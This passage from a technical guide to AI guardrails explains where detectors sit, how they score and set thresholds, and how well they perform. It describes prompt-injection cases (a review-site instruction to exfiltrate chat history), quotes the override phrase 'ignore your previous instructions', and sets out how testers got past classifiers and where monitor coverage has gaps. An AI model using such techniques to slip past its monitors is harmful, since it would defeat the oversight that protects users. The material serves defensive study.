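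Suppose a check fails to run on 1% of the bank's 10,000 daily messages. Failing closed blocks those 100 messages, nearly all of them from honest customers. Failing open lets them through unexamined, and if one message in a hundred is harmful, about one harmful message gets past each day. If failures are random, failing open seems better, but an attacker who discovers that very long messages make the check time out can send every message unexamined.

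The bank can fail open on a check for tone and fail closed on anything that leads to a refund. OpenAI recommends failing closed in cybersecurity work when a reviewer is late or unavailable, and NVIDIA's tool checks always fail closed. NVIDIA's engine also returns different messages for an outage and a policy refusal, so the application can retry after an outage without retrying requests that were refused.

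### Where to install the guardrail

Developers can put the same detector in several places. The table compares the main places, assuming the detector uses all the access it has in each.

| Place | What it can inspect | What it can control | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library inside the application | The conversation, the customer's login, documents, tool calls and results | Any step where developers attach a check | Applications whose teams didn't install it |
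| Separate service | Whatever the application sends to it | Only what the application does with the verdict, unless the service also calls the model | Steps the application doesn't submit |
| Gateway on the network | Traffic between applications, models and tools | Model and tool calls that pass through it | Steps inside the application, and traffic that takes another route |
| Cloud provider's built-in filter | Prompts and outputs of models the provider hosts, and sometimes tool calls | Requests and replies on that provider's service | The bank's own rules and models hosted elsewhere |

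A library has the best access, but developers still have to check what it reads. NVIDIA's add-on for agents evaluates only the text field of each message. Tool arguments are in a different field, so an assistant could put a customer's social security number into an outgoing email without any rail inspecting it. Tool results also bypass the input rails. In OpenAI's agent software, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails run only for the last, and tool guardrails don't cover some built-in tools, such as the one that runs shell commands.

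Running guardrails as a separate service lets several applications share one set of rules. Red Hat offers NeMo Guardrails this way. An application can submit text and get back a verdict, or it can let the service call the model and check both the request and the response. Red Hat warns that the second option may change or drop parts of the request and response, and it recommends the first for applications that use tools. Amazon's service also supports the first approach. An AWS tutorial uses it in an agent to check user messages, tool parameters before execution, and tool results.

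A gateway is attractive to a bank with dozens of assistants because a central team can enforce rules without editing each one. Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents defines eight points where a check can run, from the start of a session to its end. The gateway project agentgateway (2026) covers the four around model calls and tool calls. It leaves the start of the session, the original input, the assembled final reply and the shutdown to other software. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway feature that sends text to Amazon's guardrails and, by default, checks only the input. Red Hat still offers its gateway checks on tool calls as a preview and doesn't recommend them for production.

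Built-in filters take the least work. In Foundry, Microsoft scans user input and output for the models it sells, except audio models. It can also scan tool calls and tool responses, but this feature is in preview and works only for agents built with Microsoft's own agent service. A guardrail assigned to an agent entirely replaces the one on the underlying model. If a team gives its agent a custom guardrail without a control for violent content, the agent loses the model's control too. Administrators can use policies to require a minimum set of controls, according to Microsoft's guidance.

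Providers are also moving guardrails closer to the actions agents take. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, runs a security check on each tool call and allows or blocks the call before it executes (Microsoft, 2026). Such a check can recognise a suspicious pattern, but finding out whether Dana has already had her free card this year requires the bank's own records. For workflows with several agents, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. The bank's refund code, which should enforce the limit anyway, is therefore also the right place to check the customer's identity and fee history.

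## How detectors reach a decision

Some detectors are a few lines of code that search for a fixed pattern. Others are language models that read a written policy and reason about it, sometimes for a minute. A detector that needs little compute can run on every message, document and tool call, but it recognises only what its developers anticipated or its training data covered. Larger detectors handle context better but may take longer than a customer is willing to wait.

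### Pattern rules and entity recognisers

A regular expression describes a set of strings, such as "the letters RF, a hyphen and eight digits". Software compares it with the text character by character and returns each match with its position, so a guardrail can mask those characters and leave the rest of the message unchanged. The search takes a tiny fraction of a second, and the same text always gives the same result.

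The bank could find payment card numbers in its assistant's replies by searching for runs of 13 to 19 digits, allowing for spaces and hyphens, and applying the check-digit arithmetic described earlier. Some API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to other programs, are just as easy to find because many companies start every key they issue with a fixed prefix. For keys without one, a scanner can flag strings that look random, but order numbers and file names often look random too.

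People's names and addresses follow no fixed pattern, so products find them with entity recognisers, which are small models trained on text in which people have marked the names, places and organisations. A recogniser gives each word in a sentence a label and a score, using the neighbouring words as evidence. In Dana Reyes's message, the word "I'm" makes a name more likely to follow. Recognisers tend to make errors on rare names and names that are also ordinary words. They may miss a customer called Will, or mistake "chase" in "please chase this up" for the name of another bank.

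Pattern rules can also target attacks. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* lists a regular expression scanner alongside a trained classifier as a defence against jailbreak phrases. If many customers paste the same jailbreak into the bank's chat window, staff can block it with a new rule within hours. But a rule for "ignore your previous instructions" will miss a translation, a misspelling or a paraphrase such as "disregard what the bank told you". It will also match a message from a customer who quotes the phrase to report a scam.

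### Small classifiers

A trained classifier can recognise wording that nobody wrote a rule for. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two small classifiers for jailbreaks and prompt injections. They have 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with seven billion in the first Llama Guard. Both are encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers instead of writing a continuation, and a final layer converts that list into a probability that the text is malicious. They take only the text to be checked, without a policy or instructions. In Meta's demonstration, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a blunt demand to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000.

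Prompt Guard 2 can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the pieces in parallel. Each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each piece of a harmless document has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and the errors are independent. A 10,000-token document needs 20 pieces, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. A threshold that works well for short customer messages may therefore be too low for the bank's policy library.

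The model recognises text that resembles known attacks. The fraudster's comment in the dispute form, which politely asked for a new contact email, doesn't resemble one. A dangerous request in plain words may not either, since it contains no attempt to override anything. This probably explains why Prompt Guard 2 scores so poorly on the tests of harmful requests reported in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026). A bank that wants to catch both attacks and dangerous requests needs a second detector. Meta also recommends further training on the application's own data, because a developer can't adjust the model by editing a policy.

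### Language models trained as classifiers

The developer gives Llama Guard a longer input with four parts: numbered categories of forbidden content with a description of each, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then generates text as any language model does, starting with "safe" or "unsafe". If the first word is "unsafe", a second line lists the numbers of the violated categories.

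Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's own specialists had labelled. To make the model follow the policy in its input instead of memorising one, they sometimes deleted the category that an example violated from that policy and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. A developer can therefore swap in new categories, with or without a few examples of each, and get reasonable verdicts without retraining.

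Llama Guard's common sense is limited to what it learned in training, and Inan and colleagues adapted it using only English data. They also warn that it may itself be vulnerable to prompt injection, because it reads the suspicious text as part of its input.

Disagreement over policy causes another kind of error. The Qwen team at Alibaba argues in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that guard models and test sets follow different rules, so a safe-or-unsafe label from one is often wrong by the standards of another. Qwen3Guard therefore adds a third label, "controversial". The team trained a lenient and a severe model on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then applied the label wherever the two disagreed. Developers can treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Strict mode agreed better with some public test sets and loose mode with others. The extra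 label can't represent a rule that neither model learned, such as the bank's ban on recommending index funds.

Qwen3Guard also comes in a streaming version, which gives a verdict on each token of a reply as it appears. Training this version required labels for single tokens, but people find it hard to agree on the exact word at which a reply becomes harmful, so the team automated the labeling. For each position in a harmful reply, language models wrote several continuations. The position was labeled unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and an LLM judge also rated the text up to that point unsafe. In use, the detector flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look bad, so that a single odd token doesn't stop the reply.

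In about 86% of test replies, the first flag fell within the sentence that human reviewers had marked as the start of the harm. The streaming version is slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, which can read the whole reply, but it avoids a lot of reprocessing. If the bank ran the ordinary version after every 32 tokens of a 640-token reply, submitting all the text so far each time, it would process 32 + 64 + ... + 640 = 6,720 tokens, over ten times the length of the reply.

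### From probabilities to a score

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Llama Guard's score is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first token of its output.

Suppose that for one customer's message the logit is 1 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", and every other token has a negligible probability. Then

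P(unsafe) = e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39) = 0.27

The model will most likely output "safe", and a guardrail that uses only that word will treat this message the same as one with a score of 0.001. A guardrail that uses the score can handle this message more cautiously.

Developers can also adjust the score. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes Google's image moderation model, uses the log likelihoods (LL) of the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question of whether an item breaks a policy:

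score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

With T = 1 and α = 0, a message with probabilities of 0.27 for "Yes" and 0.73 for "No" has a score of 0.27. Raising T to 2 increases the score to 0.38, while leaving T at 1 and raising α to 0.1 increases it to 0.31. Raising either setting pulls the score toward 0.5, which makes the result look less certain.

### From a score to an action

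A threshold is the score at which the guardrail acts. The guardrail allows the message above with a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it with a threshold of 0.25. Many applications can use two thresholds. The bank might allow messages that score below 0.2, send those that score from 0.2 to 0.8 to a member of staff, and block the rest.

If the score is a true probability *p*, the bank can derive the threshold from its costs. Let *M* be the cost of missing a harmful message and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking costs less on average when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a fraudulent refund costs $200 and an annoyed customer costs $5, the threshold is 5/205, or about 0.02. For a rude reply that costs $2, it is 5/7, or about 0.71, so one threshold for every kind of failure would be a poor choice.

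A detector's score is often not the true probability that a message in the bank's own traffic is harmful. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the items that score 0.3 are harmful. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the messages are harmful, but only 1% of the bank's messages are. In the test set, a score of 0.99 means the odds of harm are 99:1. The prior odds of harm are 1:1 in the test set but 1:99 in the bank's traffic, so the same score there means a 50% chance of harm. A score of 0.5 means only a 1% chance.

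Teams often set the threshold by running the detector on harmless messages and finding the score that produces a false alarm rate they can tolerate. With 10,000 harmless messages and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold is roughly the hundredth-highest score. Meta's researchers tuned Prompt Guard 2 to a 1% false positive rate, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article about LlamaFirewall. This method doesn't require calibrated scores, but the harmless messages have to resemble those the application will receive.

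Researchers are also building detectors with more informative scores. The guard model in *FlexGuard* (2026) outputs a numeric risk score along with its categories, so developers can adjust how strict it is. *ProbGuard* (2026) defines the risk of an unfinished reply as the probability that the rest will be unsafe, and estimates it by sampling possible continuations. Its input is the main model's probabilities for the first few tokens, which contain information that the chosen words alone leave out. A company that buys access to a model may not receive those probabilities.

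### Models that read the policy at run time

Llama Guard accepts a new policy, but it was trained mainly on one set of categories and gives its verdict without written reasoning. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models trained to apply whatever policy the developer supplies. Each model takes the policy and the content to classify, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a label. The developer can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

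This approach suits rules specific to one company. The bank could write down its rule about index funds, add a few borderline cases, and start using it the same day. When staff disagree with a verdict, they can read the reasoning and may find that the policy was ambiguous.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than the model, especially for complex risks. The model also struggles to apply many rules together. When OpenAI gave the larger version several policies at once, it applied all of them correctly to only 46% of the test inputs. The model's written reasoning can also contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy, so a bank that stores it as the official explanation for blocking a customer might record a rule that doesn't exist.

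Speed is the main obstacle to live use. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, timed the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard at about 8 seconds per item with low reasoning, 22 with medium and 63 with high. Llama Guard 3 took less than one second on the same hardware. The high setting was also the least accurate of the three. OpenAI has a similar internal model and uses smaller classifiers to choose what that model examines. Sometimes the model runs in the background while the user sees the reply, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if necessary.

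In 2026, several groups tried to keep the benefit of reasoning without the delay. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained a guard model to write out its reasoning. They then replaced the written steps, a few at a time, with hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally. The finished model runs six hidden steps and outputs only the labels. It was 12.9 times as fast as a comparable guard that writes its reasoning, used 22.4 times fewer tokens, and was about as accurate.

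Staff can't read a guard's reasoning when it is hidden, but Islam and colleagues built a guard that can produce a readable version on request. It adds 32 special tokens to the input, which represent an argument that the message is safe, an argument that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. The guard processes all the tokens in one pass. When handling one message at a time, this made it 19.4 times as fast as the model it learned from, which writes out its reasoning. A separate component can turn the hidden states back into text. It runs after the verdict and doesn't influence it, so the text is a reconstruction and may not match what produced the decision.

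Kazemi Rad and colleagues at the US bank Capital One had their model assess how hard each policy is to apply and reason in writing only about the hard ones. This cut the average time from 11.6 to 7.5 seconds with no loss of accuracy. With reasoning switched off, the same model took 2.6 seconds and scored only about one point lower, which looks like the better trade-off for most live traffic.

### Three detectors in LlamaFirewall

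LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guardrail for agents, combines detectors that inspect different things. Prompt Guard 2 scans incoming text, AlignmentCheck audits the agent's reasoning and actions, and CodeShield examines code the agent has written.

Meta illustrates the first two with a travel agent that browses the web. An attacker has hidden an instruction on a review site for the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to the attacker's server. Prompt Guard 2 scores the page, and the system drops it if the score is high enough. If the classifier misses the instruction, the agent may start to follow it. AlignmentCheck then compares what the agent is doing with the user's request. Planning a beach holiday doesn't require a summary of old conversations, so AlignmentCheck halts the run before the agent sends anything.

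AlignmentCheck is a large language model, Llama 4 Maverick, instructed to look for such departures. It can catch an injection whose wording is harmless because it checks the agent's behaviour. In the bank's dispute-form case, a staff member asked for a summary and the assistant set out to change an email address, which is the kind of mismatch AlignmentCheck looks for. It is much less useful when the user is the attacker, because an agent that gives a fraudster a requested refund is doing what the user asked. It also requires an additional call to a large model, and *LlamaFirewall* calls it "still experimental".

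CodeShield uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. In Meta's example, a coding agent copies a popular but insecure snippet from a web page. The snippet inserts a user's text directly into a database command, which exposes the database to SQL injection. Prompt Guard 2 finds nothing because the page contains no attack. CodeShield rejects the code because it matches a rule for that insecure pattern, and the agent revises it until it passes. Like other pattern rules, CodeShield's can't detect a flaw that nobody has described, such as technically sound code that refunds the wrong customer.

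Meta's researchers tested LlamaFirewall in AgentDojo, an environment that plants attacks in the data agents use for ordinary tasks. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with it, across agents built on ten language models. The result supports combining a check on text with a check on behaviour, but the test covered only the attacks in AgentDojo, and a real attacker could try others.

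### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built a series of detectors for the narrower purpose of stopping people from extracting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in one of these areas, because a weapon-maker would need answers to many of them.

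Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of the properties of household chemicals but forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote questions and answers for each category. The team translated and paraphrased these, added known jailbreak techniques, and used the resulting data to train one classifier to judge the user's input and another to judge the model's output. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

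Invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused many harmless requests. A later, more practical version raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues measured that version's resistance to attacks with automated tests.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that judging inputs and outputs separately left gaps. Attackers could split a request into pieces that each looked harmless, or get the model to write an answer whose meaning was clear only to someone who had seen the question. The second problem can arise at the bank even without an attack. The reply "Yes, that's the right one" is harmless on its own, but it is a data breach if the question was whether a number belongs to the customer's former husband.

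An exchange classifier judges the answer together with its prompt. It first assesses the prompt, then reassesses the exchange as each batch of new tokens arrives. It needed 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model had to monitor the output.

To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks and gave them eight target questions. A single attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. Language models graded the detail against a checklist.

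| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

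Testers found one vulnerability in the 198,000 queries sent to the production version, compared with about four expected at the rate for the separate classifiers. With counts this small, the difference could partly be luck. The three newer versions together had eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That is better evidence that judging whole exchanges helps, although the versions also protected different Claude models and the testing rules changed.

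### What a cascade costs

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and sends only suspicious items to an expensive one. If the first stage costs *c₁* per exchange, the second costs *c₂*, and the first stage passes on a share *r* of the exchanges, the average cost is

*c₁* + *r* × *c₂*

In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. With *c₁* = 1 and *c₂* = 3, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, compared with 3 for running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 1 / 1.3, or 77% of the total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Newer models and software improvements also saved money, and the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

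Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage, because each one uses some computing time but the user never notices. A miss is more serious because the second stage never examines that exchange. If the first stage passes on 98 of 100 harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks.

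None of the paid testers found an attack that made the two-stage system answer all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The table excludes their attacks, so the rate of 0.0088 reflects only attacks from the bounty programme and isn't an upper limit on what skilled attackers can do.

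### Linear probes

Under the cascade formula, average compute would drop only from 1.3 to 1 even if the first stage passed nothing on. Reducing it much further requires a first stage that adds almost no compute, and Cunningham and colleagues found one by reusing numbers that the main model computes anyway.

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

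p(harmful) = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and Wᵀψ is the weighted sum. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b but leaves the main model unchanged.

Suppose there are only three activations, 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, with weights of 1, 2 and 1.5, and b is −3. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 1.0 + 1.8 = 1.6. Adding b gives a logit of −1.4, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.20. The real probe uses the activations from every layer, because probes that used fewer layers missed more attacks. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

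According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began as a diagnostic tool for finding what information a model's internal states contain. Making them reliable live detectors took two changes in training.

One change was to average the logits over 16 tokens. Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 6. On its own, the outlier would give a probability of 0.998 and stop the reply. The average logit is (6 − 60) / 16, or about −3.4, which gives a probability of 0.03. In live use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens serves the same purpose and uses less memory.

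The other change deals with a problem caused by labeling whole exchanges. Two replies can open with the same harmless paragraph even though only one later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe toward 0.5 throughout that paragraph, because half the examples that begin with it are labeled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each position in proportion to e raised to the power of the averaged logit. A position with a logit of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −4. The probe can give the opening paragraph a low score with almost no penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless reply.

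On stored attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

### The production system

In the final version, the probe monitors every exchange and passes on those that score above a threshold. The Haiku classifier then judges them, and the system combines the two logits:

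z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the weighted sum is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of 0.44. The classifier can therefore outweigh a slightly positive probe logit, but a very high probe logit can still outweigh the classifier.

The team ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers gave verdicts without blocking anything. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage. With *c₁* close to zero and *c₂* = 3, the average compute is 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 1.3, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Their headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold.

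The system flagged 0.05% of queries, far below the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported but slightly above the rates for the two intermediate versions. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attempts to get dangerous information, so 0.05% isn't a false positive rate. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, but no method that got the system to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unprotected model.

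A good classifier doesn't help if the code around it is faulty. In tests of the first prototype, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One tester's attack appeared to be a universal jailbreak until the team traced its success to this error. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend testing the complete system, including the code that acts on the verdict.

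Few companies could copy the whole design. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and customers of a hosted model normally can't access those activations. It also enforces one fixed policy. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), which applies probes to hacking, lists these limits and proposes future research on probes that accept a written policy. If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it could train a probe for fraud, but it would have to train it again after replacing the model. A cascade of ordinary classifiers wouldn't need this retraining, and the bank could build one from Prompt Guard 2 and a larger guard model.

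## How well guardrails perform

Suppose the bank's assistant handles a million requests a day, and one in a thousand is hostile. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 950 of the 1,000 hostile requests, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 950 / 10,940, or 8.7%. On a test set where half the requests are attacks, the same detector has a precision of 99%.

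### Rare attacks and false alarms

If π is the hostile share of requests, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this formula to the detector above.

| Hostile share of requests | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 91.3% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 49.0% | 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 10.5 |

Better recall barely improves precision when attacks are this rare. Catching all 1,000 hostile requests would raise precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. If staff spent one minute reviewing each of the 10,940 alarms, the work would take 182 hours a day, or about 23 full-time employees. Much lower alarm rates are possible for a narrow subject, since Anthropic's production classifiers flagged only 0.05% of live queries.

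Researchers have found the same drop with real detectors. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained several detectors for prompt injection and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is close to 1 only if precision (the share of flagged items that are attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that are flagged) are both high. The best detector scored 0.988 on ordinary test data, where about half the items were attacks. Its precision would be 89% if one request in ten were an attack, and 7% if one in a thousand were.

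*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven published evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples in these evaluations, and none varied that share to see how the results would change.

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which means that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session 87.9% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

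Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that audits an agent's actions. It ranked sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.930, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 9.6% of its alarms would be correct. They ran it on finished sessions, with a language model other than Meta's default and without Prompt Guard 2 in front of it. The full product may therefore do better, but a bank that plans to halt a run at every AlignmentCheck alarm should first measure the full product's precision.

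### Several checks in a row

Most applications run more than one check. If five independent checks each flag 1% of harmless requests, the share that at least one of them stops is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

At a million requests a day, that is about 49,000 harmless requests flagged. To keep the total at 1%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%. Real checks are not fully independent, and the total is lower if they tend to flag the same messages. But a detector for card numbers and a detector for insults probably overlap very little.

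Adding checks catches more violations. By NVIDIA's own figures, the first layer of guardrails raised the detection of policy violations from 75% to 83%, and further layers raised it toward 99%. Each layer also blocks a larger share of harmless requests, so a buyer needs to know that share too.

### OpenAI's jailbreak check

The jailbreak check in OpenAI's guardrail library calls a language model that the developer chooses. The results in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* come from 4,000 conversations, half of them hostile. The hostile half came from three public collections of attacks, including attacks that build up over several turns. For the other half, OpenAI had GPT-4.1 expand single harmless prompts into five-turn dialogues.

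| Model running the check | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Median delay | 95th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% | 7.4 s | 12.2 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.813 | 0% | 7.1 s | 11.6 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% | 3.0 s | 4.2 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.928 | 0% | 1.5 s | 2.1 s |

Two of the four models, including the default, have zero recall at a 1% false positive rate, though they can still catch attacks at a looser setting. The default model can reach 90% recall with 96.8% precision, which means a false positive rate of about 3% on a test set where half the conversations are attacks. It probably has zero recall at the 1% rate because it gives its highest confidence scores to more than 1% of the harmless conversations. Any threshold strict enough to avoid flagging those conversations also misses every attack.

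For the bank, a 3% false positive rate would mean about 30,000 blocked harmless requests a day. GPT-5 mini's precision of 83.2% at 95% recall implies that it flags about 19% of harmless conversations, and it is nearly as slow as GPT-5. OpenAI advises developers to start with a confidence threshold of 0.7 and raise it to 0.8 or 0.9 to reduce false positives, but with these two models, no threshold would get the false positive rate down to 1% and still catch attacks.

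The near-perfect scores of the two larger models also warrant some caution. A single model wrote all the harmless dialogues, starting from prompts labeled as neither harmful nor adversarial. The test set therefore contains few of the harmless messages from real customers that look harmful, such as a complaint that quotes a scammer's instructions.

### Delays

The accurate models in OpenAI's table are slow for a live chat. A check by GPT-4.1 adds a median of 3 seconds to the customer's wait, unless it runs in parallel with the assistant's answer. OpenAI found that leaving out the written explanation cut the median delay by 40% on average, with no loss in detection, and recommends doing so in production.

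Small models built only for this job are far faster. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed several guard models on their own hardware in batches of eight inputs. Llama Guard 3 took 29 milliseconds per input, the largest Qwen3Guard took 64, and a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict took 792. The researchers' own model, which reasons in hidden states, took 57 and was slightly more accurate on average than the one that writes out its reasoning.

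These times leave out the network and the rest of the application. In NVIDIA's test of a complete system, the first guardrail layer added about half a second and later layers added little. Reading the main model's own activations adds even less delay. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a detector of this kind that added between 0.8% and 2.3% to the total response time of a model with 122 billion parameters. Like Anthropic's probe, the detector works only for a company that runs the main model itself.

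### Emails, tables and tool calls

A detector can do well on one kind of text and fail on another. Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, tested ten prompt injection detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, using 11,250 attacks hidden in emails, 22,550 hidden in tables, and 11,248 harmless prompts. The table gives four of the results. Its last column is estimated from the precision and recall on the emails.

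| Detector | F1 on emails | F1 on tables | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 0.87 | 0.03 | about 6% |
| PIGuard | 0.86 | 0.91 | about 26% |
| Deepset | 0.78 | 0.87 | about 56% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.63 | 0.07 | about 25% |

Sentinel had the best score on emails, where it caught 82% of the attacks, but it caught only 2% on tables. If the bank had chosen it after testing it only on emails, an attacker could have evaded it by putting the same instructions in a spreadsheet of disputed payments.

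Mozilla.ai found that only PIGuard did consistently well on both the emails and the tables. But it flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, which would make it unusable as an automatic block on the bank's chat. This is hard to see from F1 scores because at least half of the test items were attacks, so even a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.67 on the emails and 0.80 on the tables.

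Similarly, Deepset's score rose from 0.78 to 0.87 because the tables contained twice as many attacks. Its error rates hardly changed, since it caught virtually every attack in both tests and the harmless prompts were the same. Those were ordinary chat prompts, so the bank can't learn from this test how often any of these detectors would flag a harmless email or table.

Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors of hijacked agents can fail even more sharply on a benchmark they weren't trained on. One detector reached an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained and tested it on AgentDojo, the environment Meta used to test LlamaFirewall. When they trained the same kind of detector on a different benchmark, it did no better than chance on AgentDojo. In both benchmarks, attacks and harmless sessions differed in superficial ways, such as fixed strings in the attack text, and a detector can learn those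 differences instead of the behaviour that matters.

Mozilla.ai also tested whether general-purpose judge models could tell a correct tool call from a faulty one. It asked a small model called FlowJudge whether each call used an existing function, had enough parameters and was relevant to the user's request. FlowJudge caught 4% of the faulty calls without examples and 52% with three worked examples.

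FlowJudge was also inconsistent. Three runs with the same examples each had an F1 of 0.5, but they did not flag the same calls as faulty. Mozilla.ai measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 or 0.27 between each pair of runs, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If "correct" and "faulty" verdicts are equally common, a kappa of 0.26 means that two runs agree on 63% of the calls, compared with 50% by chance.

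In one case, FlowJudge gave different verdicts on the same correct tool call in three runs. The first output said the call met every criterion but gave it a partial mark, the second gave it full marks, and the third said parameters were missing. FlowJudge's developers did not build it to judge tool calls, and newer models may be better. Still, a team that runs a judge once and records a stable average could miss this problem, so it should run the judge on the same items several times and compare the individual verdicts.

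### Different datasets, different scores

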